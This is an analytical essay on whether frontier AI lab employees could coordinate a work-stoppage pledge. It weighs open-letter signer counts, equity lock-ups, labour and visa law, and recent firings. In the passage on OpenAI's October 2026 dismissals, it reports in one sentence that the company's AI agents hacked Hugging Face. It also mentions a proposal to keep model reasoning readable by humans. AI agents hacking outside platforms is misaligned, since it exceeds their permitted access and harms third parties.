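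Nearly 50 OpenAI employees and 175 Google employees signed the letter early on, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*. The totals later reached more than 100 at OpenAI and nearly 1,000 at Google, according to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. The combined total may have grown about fivefold because people were waiting for others to go first, or because they heard about the letter later. The Google signers could have come from anywhere in a very large company, so their number is weak evidence of how many of the people who build its AI models took part.

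The risk to each signer was modest, especially for those who stayed anonymous, and OpenAI's leadership was not wholly opposed to them. Altman had told staff he was working on a Pentagon contract with the same safety limits Anthropic wanted. More than 600 Google employees later wrote to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to keep the company's AI out of all classified work. Google still agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified work for "any lawful use", and OpenAI and several other companies also made deals.

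### The largest letter

In July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier" let employees raise an alarm with their employers' approval. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. It had more than 1,100 signatures at launch and 1,224 by the time thezvi wrote about it the next day. A public website listed the signers by name, though one well-known OpenAI employee appeared under his online pseudonym, roon.

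The shares by lab that thezvi reproduces come from Andrew Trask, who searched the website for each company's name and divided the results by LinkedIn staff figures:

| Lab | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The arithmetic is right, but the staff figures are doubtful. Another estimate puts OpenAI's workforce in 2026 at about 4,500, less than half the LinkedIn figure, which would raise the share of its staff who signed to nearly 8 percent. The ranking may therefore be more reliable than the percentages, though OpenAI comes close to Anthropic on that estimate. The table also leaves out signers at Meta and smaller companies. Many employees who didn't sign may never have been asked, because the organizers seem to have concentrated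 on prominent researchers.

The pledge proposed in May 2026 needs N signers at every lab on its list. If N were 100 and everyone who signed the letter had signed the pledge instead, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would all have had enough signers. The pledge would still have failed, because it also needs signers at xAI, where thezvi noticed none, and at two Chinese companies.

Most people who signed the letter probably wouldn't have signed the pledge anyway. The letter asked only for the means of slowing down later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. An Anthropic employee had little to fear from signing, because the request was so limited and the company's leaders had signed too. OpenAI and Anthropic could also endorse the letter without changing what they were doing.

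### The vote at Google DeepMind

In 2018, Google staff protested against the company's contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project, and Google let the contract lapse in 2019. This is an encouraging precedent for employees who want to stop a particular use of AI. The protest changed what Google did, but it didn't end the project, because Palantir took over the work.

Successes like this have since become less common, according to *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025), which found 153 political actions by Google and Microsoft workers reported in American newspapers. Anonymous press leaks and quiet internal protests, such as petitions, each made up 22 percent, and lawsuits made up 16 percent. None of these requires a worker to stop working. Abdalla attributes the declining success rate partly to retaliation and partly to contracts written so that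 a company can't cancel them under pressure from its staff. The sample includes only actions that newspapers covered, so it probably misses threats that managers settled in private.

Staff at DeepMind's UK offices voted to unionize in spring 2026, after the letters about military work had failed. Lovely describes the vote as a first for a frontier AI company. His account, which draws on reporting by the Guardian, includes no vote tally. Workers who spoke anonymously to the newspaper cited the Pentagon deal that Google was then close to reaching and the Israeli military's use of Google's technology as reasons.

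Those who voted to join wanted Google to promise not to develop technology whose main purpose is to cause harm or injury, to set up an independent ethics body, and to let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. Pay was not among these demands. If Google refused, they would consider protests and "research strikes", in which staff would avoid work likely to significantly improve products such as Gemini, Google's AI model, but keep making minor updates so that managers would not notice.

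A research strike resembles the safety-only work that the May 2026 proposal would allow its signers. It may also do participants little harm, provided that nobody catches them. But a hidden strike would be as hard for colleagues to detect as for managers. An employee willing to slow down only if 50 others did could not tell whether they were doing so, and neither could an organizer. Google would also have little reason to make concessions unless the workers told it they were striking.

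The union vote resembles a conditional pledge more closely than any of the letters do. One worker's vote for a union achieves little unless many colleagues vote the same way, and if the vote fails, its supporters have not had to strike or resign. DeepMind's staff have thus shown that they will join an effort that depends on their colleagues, at least when the immediate commitment is small. They had raised the possibility of a research strike but had not promised to take part in one.

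### How few costly cases there are

These cases vary less in what people asked for than in what they offered to give up.

| Action | Who joined | What they offered to give up | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff letter, 2023 | 97% of staff | Their jobs, though Microsoft had offered others | The board's answer |
| "A Right to Warn", 2024 | 13 current and former employees | Nothing, but they risked retaliation | Nothing |
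| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | About 1,100 employees | Nothing | Nothing |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | 1,224 employees | Nothing | Nothing |
| DeepMind UK vote, 2026 | Unknown share of UK staff | Nothing yet; research strikes possible | Colleagues' votes, then Google's answer |

Lab employees have joined low-risk statements in large numbers, but not in large proportions, and they may make risky threats only when the demand also serves their financial interests. "Pacing the Frontier" was about as safe as a letter on AI risk could be, yet Trask's figures suggest that less than a tenth of Anthropic's staff signed it. Almost everyone at OpenAI signed the apparently riskier letter of 2023. Employees who thought that signing was expected of them, and that they would never have to leave, may not have seen it as risky at all.

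The second part rests on a single mass threat, made by OpenAI's staff in November 2023. They had a share sale to save, but they also had jobs waiting and the support of their senior colleagues. They worked at a single company of fewer than 800 people, and the crisis peaked over one weekend. Any of these other conditions could have mattered more than the money, and there is no second case with some of the conditions but not others.

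A smaller episode suggests that money isn't always necessary. In OpenAI's early years, its leaders discussed a fundraising scheme known internally as the "countries plan", in which world powers would compete to fund the company. They dropped it after several employees talked about quitting, according to a New Yorker investigation quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. Hedley, a former employee, recalled that Altman gave more weight to the risk of losing staff than to the risk of a war between great powers. Brockman says he was not serious about the plan. If that is true, it may not have gone ahead even if no one had talked about quitting.

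Nothing in that account suggests the employees would have gained financially from stopping the plan. They may not have had much to lose, since many of OpenAI's early programmers had taken large pay cuts to work for what was then a nonprofit. The episode supports Alexander's argument that a few valued researchers can influence a lab by threatening to leave, but it does not show that hundreds would make the same threat, or that employees with valuable shares would do so today.

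## Unvested and illiquid equity

An engineer who leaves a frontier lab today may give up shares worth several million dollars, unlike OpenAI's early programmers. When the idea of a shared resignation contract appeared in 2026, one reader objected that unvested shares made the incentives so bad that few employees would ever sign.

### How labs pay staff in shares

New employees at a lab usually receive equity, meaning shares or rights to shares, that vests, or becomes theirs, gradually. They receive the unvested part only if they stay until a set date. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, received 14 million options when the company hired him in 2024, each a right to buy one share at a fixed price of $1.30, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A quarter of his options vested after one year, and the rest vest monthly over the following three years. Labs also grant restricted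 stock units, which are promises to hand over shares once the holder has worked there long enough and any other conditions are met.

An employee's equity is illiquid if they own the shares but cannot freely sell them. In the United States, holders of restricted shares can sell them to the public only if the company registers the shares with regulators or an exemption applies, according to *Shares eligible for future sale*, a model text from the law firm Cooley. Staff at a private company therefore tend to wait for a tender offer, in which the company or its investors offer to buy shares at a set price for a limited time. The company decides when to hold one, who may take part and how much each person may sell.

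A stock market listing brings in many more buyers, but employees usually agree to a lock-up, a period after the listing when they may not sell. This is meant to keep a rush of sales from pushing down the price.

### Current terms at the three labs

OpenAI is private and has not published a prospectus, so press reports are the main source on its equity terms. *OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026) describes three sales of staff shares: $1.5 billion in November 2024, $6.6 billion in October 2025 and about $7 billion in August 2026. The valuation used to price the shares rose from $157 billion to $852 billion over that period. Outside investors bought the shares in the first two sales, and OpenAI bought them with its own money in the third.

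More than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold shares in October 2025, for an average of nearly $11 million each. About 75 reached the $30 million limit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Sellers had to have held their shares for at least two years, which excluded recent hires.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. That month, The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026) cited a New York Times report that Altman had ruled out listing at a valuation below $1 trillion. The company now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

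Anthropic also filed confidentially in June, and its shares began trading on November 19. Its earlier sales were smaller than OpenAI's, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026), which cites The Information. In a 2025 buyback, people with at least two years' service could sell up to 20 percent of their shares, with a limit of $2 million per person, The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported. A much larger tender offer in April 2026 bought about $4.66 billion of shares at $25.91 each, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. By June, staff at the two companies had cashed out $14 billion, according to Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026).

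Anthropic set its listing price at $83. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* describes unusually strict rules on when its staff can sell their shares. They could sell 10 percent on the first day, and can sell another 35 percent after the company publishes its annual results early in 2027. After that, most must use preset trading plans, which are written commitments to the number of shares, the price and the date. Many will have to wait 60 days between making a plan and selling under it. The lock-up also covers former employees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, and the founders must hold most of their shares for up to a year.

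Much of Anthropic's staff equity has yet to vest. At the end of September 2026, the company's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, about $73 billion of it on vested options, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. The workforce had grown from about 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300, so at least four in five employees had been there for less than two years. Most of the company's stock units require four years of service, and none could vest before the listing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*.

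Google DeepMind employees can lose unvested equity, but little of their vested equity is illiquid. Google's shares have traded publicly since 2004, so employees who receive stock units in its parent company, Alphabet, can sell the shares soon after they vest, subject to the company's trading rules.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI employees could not count on keeping even the shares they had already earned. That May, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left in April, refused anyway. He expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of his net worth.

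Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the clause embarrassed him and that he hadn't known about it. Piper then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. The company could also exclude former employees from tender offers, which would have left them almost no way to sell their shares.

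Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the ban on criticism. Kokotajlo kept his shares, and former employees could sell in the tender offers of 2025 and 2026.

An OpenAI employee considering a pledge in early 2024 had to worry about losing all her equity, including shares she had earned years before. That threat no longer formally exists, so it can't directly explain why there is no pledge today. It may have left some employees suspicious, and OpenAI still decides when they can sell. Anthropic's staff will depend less on their employer's goodwill as their lock-up ends, because they can then sell their shares on the public market.

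### What an employee would lose

Suppose an engineer owns $3 million of shares and has another $4 million that will vest evenly over the next four years, or $250,000 every three months. She signed a conditional pledge to stop work for three months, and the pledge has taken effect.

If her employer treats the stoppage as unpaid leave and pauses her vesting, the next $250,000 and every later instalment arrive three months late. She loses that money only if she leaves the company before the schedule ends. If her employer dismisses her on the first day, she forfeits the whole $4 million, as she would under a pledge to resign. If the stoppage cuts the share price by 20 percent, she loses $600,000 on the shares she already owns, and her unvested equity also falls in value.

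The table shows what her equity would be worth in each case, leaving out her salary.

| Outcome | Owned shares | Unvested equity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stoppage | $3.0 million | $4.0 million | $7.0 million |
| Stoppage, and she kept working | $2.4 million | $3.2 million | $5.6 million |
| Stoppage, and she took tolerated leave | $2.4 million | $3.2 million, three months late | $5.6 million |
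| Stoppage, and she lost her job | $2.4 million | Nothing | $2.4 million |

She keeps her owned shares in every case, even if she cannot yet sell them. If she worked at Anthropic, she could have sold $300,000 of them on the day of the listing and could sell another $1.05 million after the annual results. Staying in her job would not end the lock-up any sooner, so illiquid shares are a weaker reason to stay than they first appear. (Options complicate this, because people who leave often have a limited time to use them and may owe tax on shares they can't yet sell.)

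Illiquidity does make it hard for her to avoid the fall in price by selling before the pledge activates, because she would have to time the sale around a 60-day wait. Selling because she knew a confidential pledge was close to its threshold might also count as insider trading.

Under the signer's rule, pB > s + ac, the activation cost c includes only what she would lose by keeping her promise. The fall in price reduces B instead, because non-signers bear it too. Keeping her promise therefore costs her $3.2 million if her employer dismisses her for it, and at most $200,000 (three months of vesting at the lower price) if her employer tolerates the leave.

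Under the assumptions used earlier, the pledge has a 10 percent chance of activating, she has a 1 percent chance of being pivotal, and signing costs her $20,000. If she expects dismissal, her expected cost is $340,000, and she should sign only if the joint action is worth more than $34 million to her. If she expects tolerated leave, her expected cost is at most $40,000, and the joint action needs to be worth only $4 million. Both thresholds apply to the action's value after subtracting the $1.4 million she would lose from the fall in price.

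That $1.4 million should barely affect her choice. Her signature causes the fall only if the pledge would fail without it, so the expected cost of signing is $14,000. The fall could still make her hope the pledge fails, and if most of her colleagues feel the same, few of them will want to organize one.

The 20 percent figure is invented, and the real fall could be much larger or smaller. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that Anthropic's shares fell by as much as 10 percent before the market opened on the morning after its listing, amid fears that insiders would sell. A stoppage by its researchers would presumably worry investors more. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* interprets the prospectus as putting recursive self-improvement at the centre of the business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. But if all the labs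 stopped together, none would fall behind, and they could keep selling the models they already have.

The engineer loses by far the most if she is dismissed. Equity is a strong reason not to pledge to resign, but a weak reason not to pledge to take leave that her employer would tolerate.

### Whether the record fits

If equity holds employees back, they should become more willing to stop work after they have sold a lot of shares. OpenAI's staff have had two opportunities to sell, in October 2025 and August 2026, and no pledge followed either sale. Four months after the first, a little over 100 of them signed "We Will Not Be Divided", which did not ask them to give up anything. The second came shortly before the wave of private organizing in September, but Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic is a likelier cause of the organizing.

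Employees are also likely to be less willing to take risks just before a listing, when leaving would cost them the most. An Anthropic employee who resigned in April 2026 and valued her unvested shares at that month's tender price would have underestimated her loss by more than two thirds, because the shares listed at $83 seven months later.

Anthropic's approaching listing didn't keep its employees quiet. In July, they signed "Pacing the Frontier" at a higher rate than OpenAI's employees, though Anthropic had endorsed it. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that Coxon resigned in September before his equity had vested, and that several colleagues still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his concerns. But employees who speak out don't lose any shares unless they are fired for it. None of these colleagues is known to have stopped work, so they may have been waiting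 for the listing. There will be a better test of this in 2027, once Anthropic's employees have been able to sell nearly half of their shares.

An explanation based mainly on money fits the years before the boom less well. By late 2023, a LessWrong commenter had already suggested that engineers at all the major labs quit together. OpenAI was then worth about a tenth of what it is now. Asianet Newsable puts Anthropic's value at less than $20 billion two years before its listing, compared with about $1.5 trillion at the listing price. Employees had much less to lose then, but no pledge attracted signers, so something other than equity must have prevented one, even if equity may be enough to do so today. Fewer employees may have wanted a pause at the time, and nobody is known to have organized a pledge.

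Google DeepMind provides a comparison from the same year. Its staff can sell their shares as they vest, and a stoppage there would probably hurt the share price less, because Alphabet has large businesses besides AI models. As the equity explanation predicts, staff at its UK offices have come closest to a conditional pledge, by voting for a union and raising the possibility of research strikes. But they also work under British labour law and were angry about military contracts, which could also explain their actions. They have not promised to stop developing AI either.

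A few people, including Kokotajlo and Coxon, have been willing to accept the loss. Both acted alone, with no assurance that others would join them, which is a bigger sacrifice than a pledge would require. Their decisions show that money does not deter everyone, but they are poor evidence of what the colleagues who stayed would do, because people who care least about their equity or most about the danger are the most likely to resign on their own. Each such departure leaves the remaining workforce slightly less likely to sign.

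### Can rich employees afford it?

One objection is that many lab employees are now rich enough to lose their unvested shares with little effect on their lives. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimated that 598 Anthropic employees, excluding the founders, would hold at least $100 million of equity after the listing. Sacra, a research firm, estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees could hold at least $1 million in vested equity before tax. Both estimates come from models, and Reuters, in a report carried by VCCircle, could not verify either. But even if Hill's number is four times too high, about 150 people at one lab could give up $4 million without changing how they live, which would be enough people to meet a threshold of 100.

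The richest employees are not always the ones whose absence would slow research. At Anthropic, wealth depends heavily on when someone joined. Options outstanding at the end of 2023 let their holders buy shares at an average of 52 cents. Hill's chief executive expects early junior hires to do better than senior people who arrived just before the listing. In May 2024, Anthropic advertised a job managing executives' calendars and expenses, with equity as a major part of the pay. A pledge that appealed mainly to wealthy staff might collect many signatures from people who don't train models.

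Elite researchers can have far more than $4 million at stake. Curi reports that competition for them pushed pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. She adds that they get favourable vesting schedules, and their bargaining power should make dismissal less likely. Researchers and other employees told her they had helped push OpenAI to work with state lawmakers instead of resisting regulation. If speaking up gets results, researchers who could easily afford to stop working have less reason to do so.

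Some employees also plan to give their shares away. Anthropic gives staff special voting shares, almost entirely in proportion to the equity they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi. If an employee forfeited $4 million that she had meant to donate, the charity would lose the money and her own standard of living wouldn't change. She might refuse to sign a conditional pledge for unselfish reasons, especially if the charity works on AI safety.

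The reply rebuts the claim that lab employees can't afford to stop. It is less convincing for newer staff, who make up most of Anthropic's workforce and may have large grants but few vested shares. A pledge that needs 90 percent of engineers to sign would need newer staff too.

### Changing how labs pay

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a post on an online forum, considers the same problem from the company's side. If a lab paused its most advanced work, the people who train its models might defy the pause or join a rival that had not paused. The post predicts that a sudden pause would provoke a backlash as large as the one over Altman's firing. A lab that foresaw this would be reluctant to pause, so the post suggests giving staff early warning, planning other work for them, and offering unhappy employees paid time off, for several years if necessary.

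In the discussion, one commenter argued that labs should pay employees mainly in money that would keep its value if development stopped, and another proposed buying back shares that staff already owned. A third objected that a lab paying its researchers to stay idle would give up its lead, and would keep scarce talent from competitors only until enough new people had learned the same skills.

A buyback would protect the engineer in the example from the $600,000 loss on her owned shares. OpenAI's $7 billion purchase in August 2026 protected everyone who sold from a similar loss on the shares they sold, although nobody has suggested that OpenAI meant it to prepare for a pause. But a buyback of owned shares wouldn't protect the $4 million she would forfeit if dismissed. Replacing future grants with cash wouldn't fully solve that either, since she would still lose the pay she had not yet earned.

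Cash would also be expensive. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic expects to record $26.8 billion in future expenses for equity it has already granted, which is an accounting figure, not the shares' current market value. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, but thezvi puts its commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion.

A more useful protection would be a promise that vesting continues through a stoppage, or that nobody loses unvested equity for taking part. Employees could bargain for this through a union. A company planning its own pause might agree to it, and an early version of Anthropic's safety policy promised to manage the company's finances so that it could support a pause in training. But few companies would choose to reduce what employees lose financially by stopping work against the company's wishes, and thezvi reads Anthropic's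 prospectus as ruling out a slowdown unless the whole industry slows down.

Employees could set up a strike fund without the company's consent. If 100 engineers like the one in the example all lost their jobs after a 20 percent fall in the share price, replacing their forfeited equity would cost $320 million. That is less than 0.3 percent of the paper gains on Anthropic's options in September 2026, so a few of the richest employees could compensate colleagues who have more to lose. No such fund is publicly known to exist at any frontier lab.

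## Dismissal, blacklisting and visas

An employee considering a pledge may fear being fired, losing her work visa, or being blacklisted across the industry. A strike fund could compensate her for the shares she forfeits if she is fired, but it could not get her another job in the industry or, if she is a foreign national, keep her in the country.

The timing of each risk also matters, because under the signer's rule, pB > s + ac, she multiplies only the activation cost, c, by the chance of activation, a.

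| Fear | At signing | At activation |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Only if her employer learns that she signed | Her employer can see that she has stopped work |
| Blacklisting | Only if the names reach other employers | Other employers may learn who stopped |
| Losing a visa | Only if her employer fires her | At once if she resigns; if she strikes, only if she loses her job |

An employer may learn who signed even if the organizer keeps the names secret. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post on unionizing warns that companies trace leaks by checking how often each employee opened the leaked document, because someone agonizing over a disclosure tends to reread it. Signing on a personal phone leaves fewer traces at work, but OpenAI's security team asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones during a leak investigation in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats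 that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

### What US labour law protects

Most private employers in the United States can fire people for any reason the law does not forbid. The National Labor Relations Act forbids them to fire employees for concerted activity, with or without a union, if the aim is collective bargaining or "other mutual aid or protection". In Eastex v. NLRB (1978), the Supreme Court held that protected activity can include appeals beyond the employees' own workplace. It added that the link between an activity and their interests as employees can be too weak for the Act to apply.

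Microsoft's dismissal of two employees shows how this test applies to a political cause. The two had organized a protest at its headquarters over the war in Gaza, as part of a campaign against its cloud contracts with the Israeli government. Security told them to move off company property, and they refused. In July 2026, lawyers at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, concluded that Microsoft had fired them lawfully. Bass, Berry & Sims' *NLRB Advice Memo Clears Employer In Political Protest Firings* (2026) explains that the protest invitation linked to a months-old petition but did not otherwise mention workplace concerns. The lawyers also rejected the argument that the contracts could hurt employees' pay by damaging Microsoft's reputation. According to the NLRB memo, Microsoft had taken no action over the petition.

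A pledge to stop AI development because it might kill everyone would probably fail the same test. Alexander thinks the law treats a general disaster as a workplace issue only if it would harm working conditions more than it would harm everything else, so it isn't enough that human extinction would end everyone's employment. He suggests demands more closely tied to working conditions, such as whistleblower protections, adequate staffing of safety teams, or limits on recursive self-improvement, which would automate researchers' own jobs.

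Adding such a demand might make a pledge safer to sign. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Fired Techies Who Aided Warehouse Workers, NLRB Memo Says* reports that, in an earlier case, NLRB lawyers sided with two Amazon technology workers. The company had fired them 90 minutes after their climate group invited thousands of colleagues to an online meeting about warehouse conditions. A 2024 NLRB decision also protects activity partly aimed at improving working conditions, even if that isn't the main aim. But the agency's general counsel, Crystal Carey, wants that decision overturned, so employees can't rely on it for long.

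The Act does not protect supervisors. It defines a supervisor as someone who uses independent judgement to hire, fire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or who can effectively recommend such decisions. Leading a team does not automatically make a researcher a supervisor. But the Act probably does not cover some of the senior people whose names would carry most weight on a pledge, so their employer could fire them for signing.

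Even employees whom the Act protects can lose their positions by striking. In NLRB v. Mackay Radio (1938), the Supreme Court said that an employer may permanently replace economic strikers, who strike over matters such as pay or conditions. Replaced strikers legally remain employees and have first claim on suitable vacancies, but a vacancy may never appear. Workers who strike against an unfair labour practice, such as the illegal firing of a colleague, have a stronger right to return.

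Signers' legal protection also depends on the form of the stoppage. The May 2026 proposal would let signers come to the office and refuse to work on anything except safety. US labour law generally does not protect partial strikes, in which employees stay on the job and choose which tasks to do. If the pledge made a workplace demand, a signer who walked out would have a better legal claim than one who came to work and did only safety work.

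Enforcement is slow and depends on who runs the NLRB. An employee cannot sue under the Act herself, because its general counsel decides which cases to bring. In 2024, the NLRB accused SpaceX of firing eight engineers over an open letter criticising its chief executive, Elon Musk. The NLRB dropped the case two years later, after another agency claimed jurisdiction over SpaceX under the law for airlines and railways. That law lacks equivalent protections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Labor board gives up oversight of SpaceX in victory for Musk* (2026).

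Fox Business' *NLRB dismisses SpaceX case over fired engineers, signals no future enforcement action* notes that SpaceX has acquired xAI. The jurisdiction decision rested on SpaceX's flights, so it may not apply to the people who train xAI's models. But xAI is one of the labs listed in the May proposal, and its staff have particular reason to doubt that the NLRB would help them.

California law may protect employees more for signing a call for a pause than for stopping work. The state's Labor Code bars employers from controlling employees' political activities or threatening dismissal to influence them. A court might count signing as political activity, but that would not entitle the signer to stop doing her job.

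### Reporting a danger and refusing to work

Whistleblower laws mostly protect disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks. They can report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the authorities, or to certain people inside the company. If a researcher reports the danger and then refuses to train the model, the act does not protect the refusal.

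Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code goes further. It covers employees in any job and protects them if they refuse to take part in an activity that would break a law or regulation. Training a more capable model is generally legal, so the section would not help most people who signed the May proposal.

The section might cover some signers if the pledge's red line were chosen carefully. The 2026 act requires large AI developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. If a pledge took effect when a company broke its own framework, signers whose work was part of the breach could argue that they were refusing to break the law. The argument would be weaker for signers working on something else, and it would not help anyone before the company broke its framework.

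### The 60-day limit for visa holders

The H-1B, the main US visa for skilled foreign workers, ties a worker's right to stay in the country to a sponsoring employer. If the job ends, federal regulations let her stay for up to 60 days, or until her authorized stay expires if that comes sooner. To stay longer, she must change her immigration status or find a new employer who will file a petition for her. Losing her job can also set back an application for permanent residence.

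The 60 days begin whether she resigns or her employer fires her. If signers carried out a pledge to resign, the 60 days would therefore begin at about the same time for all those on H-1Bs, and the employers best able to sponsor them would be the companies they had just left. But under immigration regulations, an H-1B worker does not lose her status solely by taking part in a strike or other work stoppage. A pledge to strike is therefore much safer for her than a pledge to resign, provided that her employer doesn't fire her in response.

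The proposal for a shared resignation contract suggested that nonprofits could hire visa holders who resigned, because the annual limit on new H-1B visas does not apply to nonprofits. The exemption actually covers only some nonprofits, mainly research organizations and those connected to universities. But most people who already hold an H-1B would not need it, since they have already used a place under the limit and can move to another sponsor. The greater difficulty is finding enough real jobs, because a nonprofit cannot sponsor people to sit idle and might have to take on dozens of researchers within two months.

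The risk of losing a visa can explain why some employees refuse to sign, but not why citizens and permanent residents do. The open letters can't show how much the visa risk matters, because they do not list signers' immigration status.

### Acting together across companies

A pledge that covers several labs may also raise an antitrust problem for employees. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and it applies to individuals as well as companies. Congress has largely exempted ordinary labour organizing, and courts generally don't apply the Act to workers who pursue their own interests without joining forces with employers. In Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3 (1945), the Supreme Court held that an electrical workers' union had lost its exemption by helping manufacturers and contractors keep competitors out of New York.

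Employees would therefore take a greater risk if their companies used them to make a deal that the companies could not make themselves. Alexander gives the example of two unions refusing to build the same model design, and writes that its legality might depend on how much it looked like a "nod-and-wink" deal between the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. He also notes that informal groups have fewer antitrust exemptions than recognized unions. He would still welcome a borderline case, because he expects good publicity, weak penalties and a lawsuit that might still be under way by the time he expects advanced AI. An employee who could become a defendant may be less willing to take that risk.

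Management's approval of a pledge would make dismissal less likely, as it did for signers of "Pacing the Frontier", but it could make a joint stoppage look more like an agreement between competitors. A pledge written and run by employees alone is less likely to look that way, but some risk remains because its main purpose would be to slow the development of a product, not to improve pay or conditions.

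Employers would have trouble getting a federal court to order strikers back to work. In Jacksonville Bulk Terminals v. International Longshoremen's Association (1982), dockworkers refused to load cargo bound for the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan. The Supreme Court held that the legal limits on injunctions in labour disputes applied even though the dockworkers' motive was political. The ruling does not stop employers from firing strikers.

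### British law

Google DeepMind's London staff are covered by British law, which requires a union to hold a ballot and give the employer notice before a strike. The dispute must also be mainly about matters such as working conditions, dismissals or the allocation of work, so a strike intended mainly to slow AI development might not be protected. Dismissing someone for taking part in a protected strike is automatically unfair, and the Employment Rights Act 2025 removed the earlier 12-week limit on this protection.

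British law does not protect strikes in support of another employer's workers. A stoppage at DeepMind that began only because OpenAI had crossed a red line could therefore be unprotected. A union vote over DeepMind's own military work, like the one in spring 2026, fits British law better than a pledge covering several companies.

British whistleblower law also mainly protects disclosure. A separate rule covers employees who take appropriate steps to protect themselves or others from danger they reasonably believe is serious and imminent. A researcher who refused to train a model might invoke this rule but would have trouble showing that a catastrophe was imminent.

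### Dismissals at Google and OpenAI

In April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and California over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract for Google and Amazon to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google fired 28 people within days and about 20 more the following week. It said everyone it fired had taken part in disruptive activity inside its buildings, while the protest's organizers said some were bystanders. The episode shows that a large technology company will fire dozens of employees at once, but it is weaker evidence of what Google would do if dozens of its leading AI researchers stopped work.

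OpenAI has dismissed far fewer people, but those it dismissed worked closer to AI model development. In April 2024, it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, as Woo and Palazzolo first reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. What he allegedly leaked is not publicly known.

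According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a document on safety and security that he had shared with outside researchers, and that such sharing was normal practice at OpenAI. He said he had removed the confidential information. In thezvi's summary of his account, the company objected only to a line about planning for human-level AI in 2027 or 2028, although this matched the superalignment team's public mission. It also accused him of being unforthcoming because he could not remember who had received the document.

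OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 is more relevant to pledges, because two of them had been working with people outside the company. That summer, Mikita Balesni and colleagues drafted a proposal for AI companies to avoid designs that would stop humans from reading a model's reasoning. He discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says he had permission to speak to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and sent him a version without company secrets. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit investigating how the company's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, had signed "Pacing the Frontier".

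On September 1, The Information published a story about a new technique in OpenAI's latest model. OpenAI began looking for the source, and Balesni says its investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages in their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week after the phone checks, OpenAI fired all three researchers in simultaneous meetings.

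OpenAI said the three safety researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said in an October 9 statement, carried in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that its investigation had found a breach that went beyond what the researchers described in a public letter. The company denied firing them for raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason for the firings.

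All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and they say they never received a written explanation. Greenblatt also denies being the source. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI cited only how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself.

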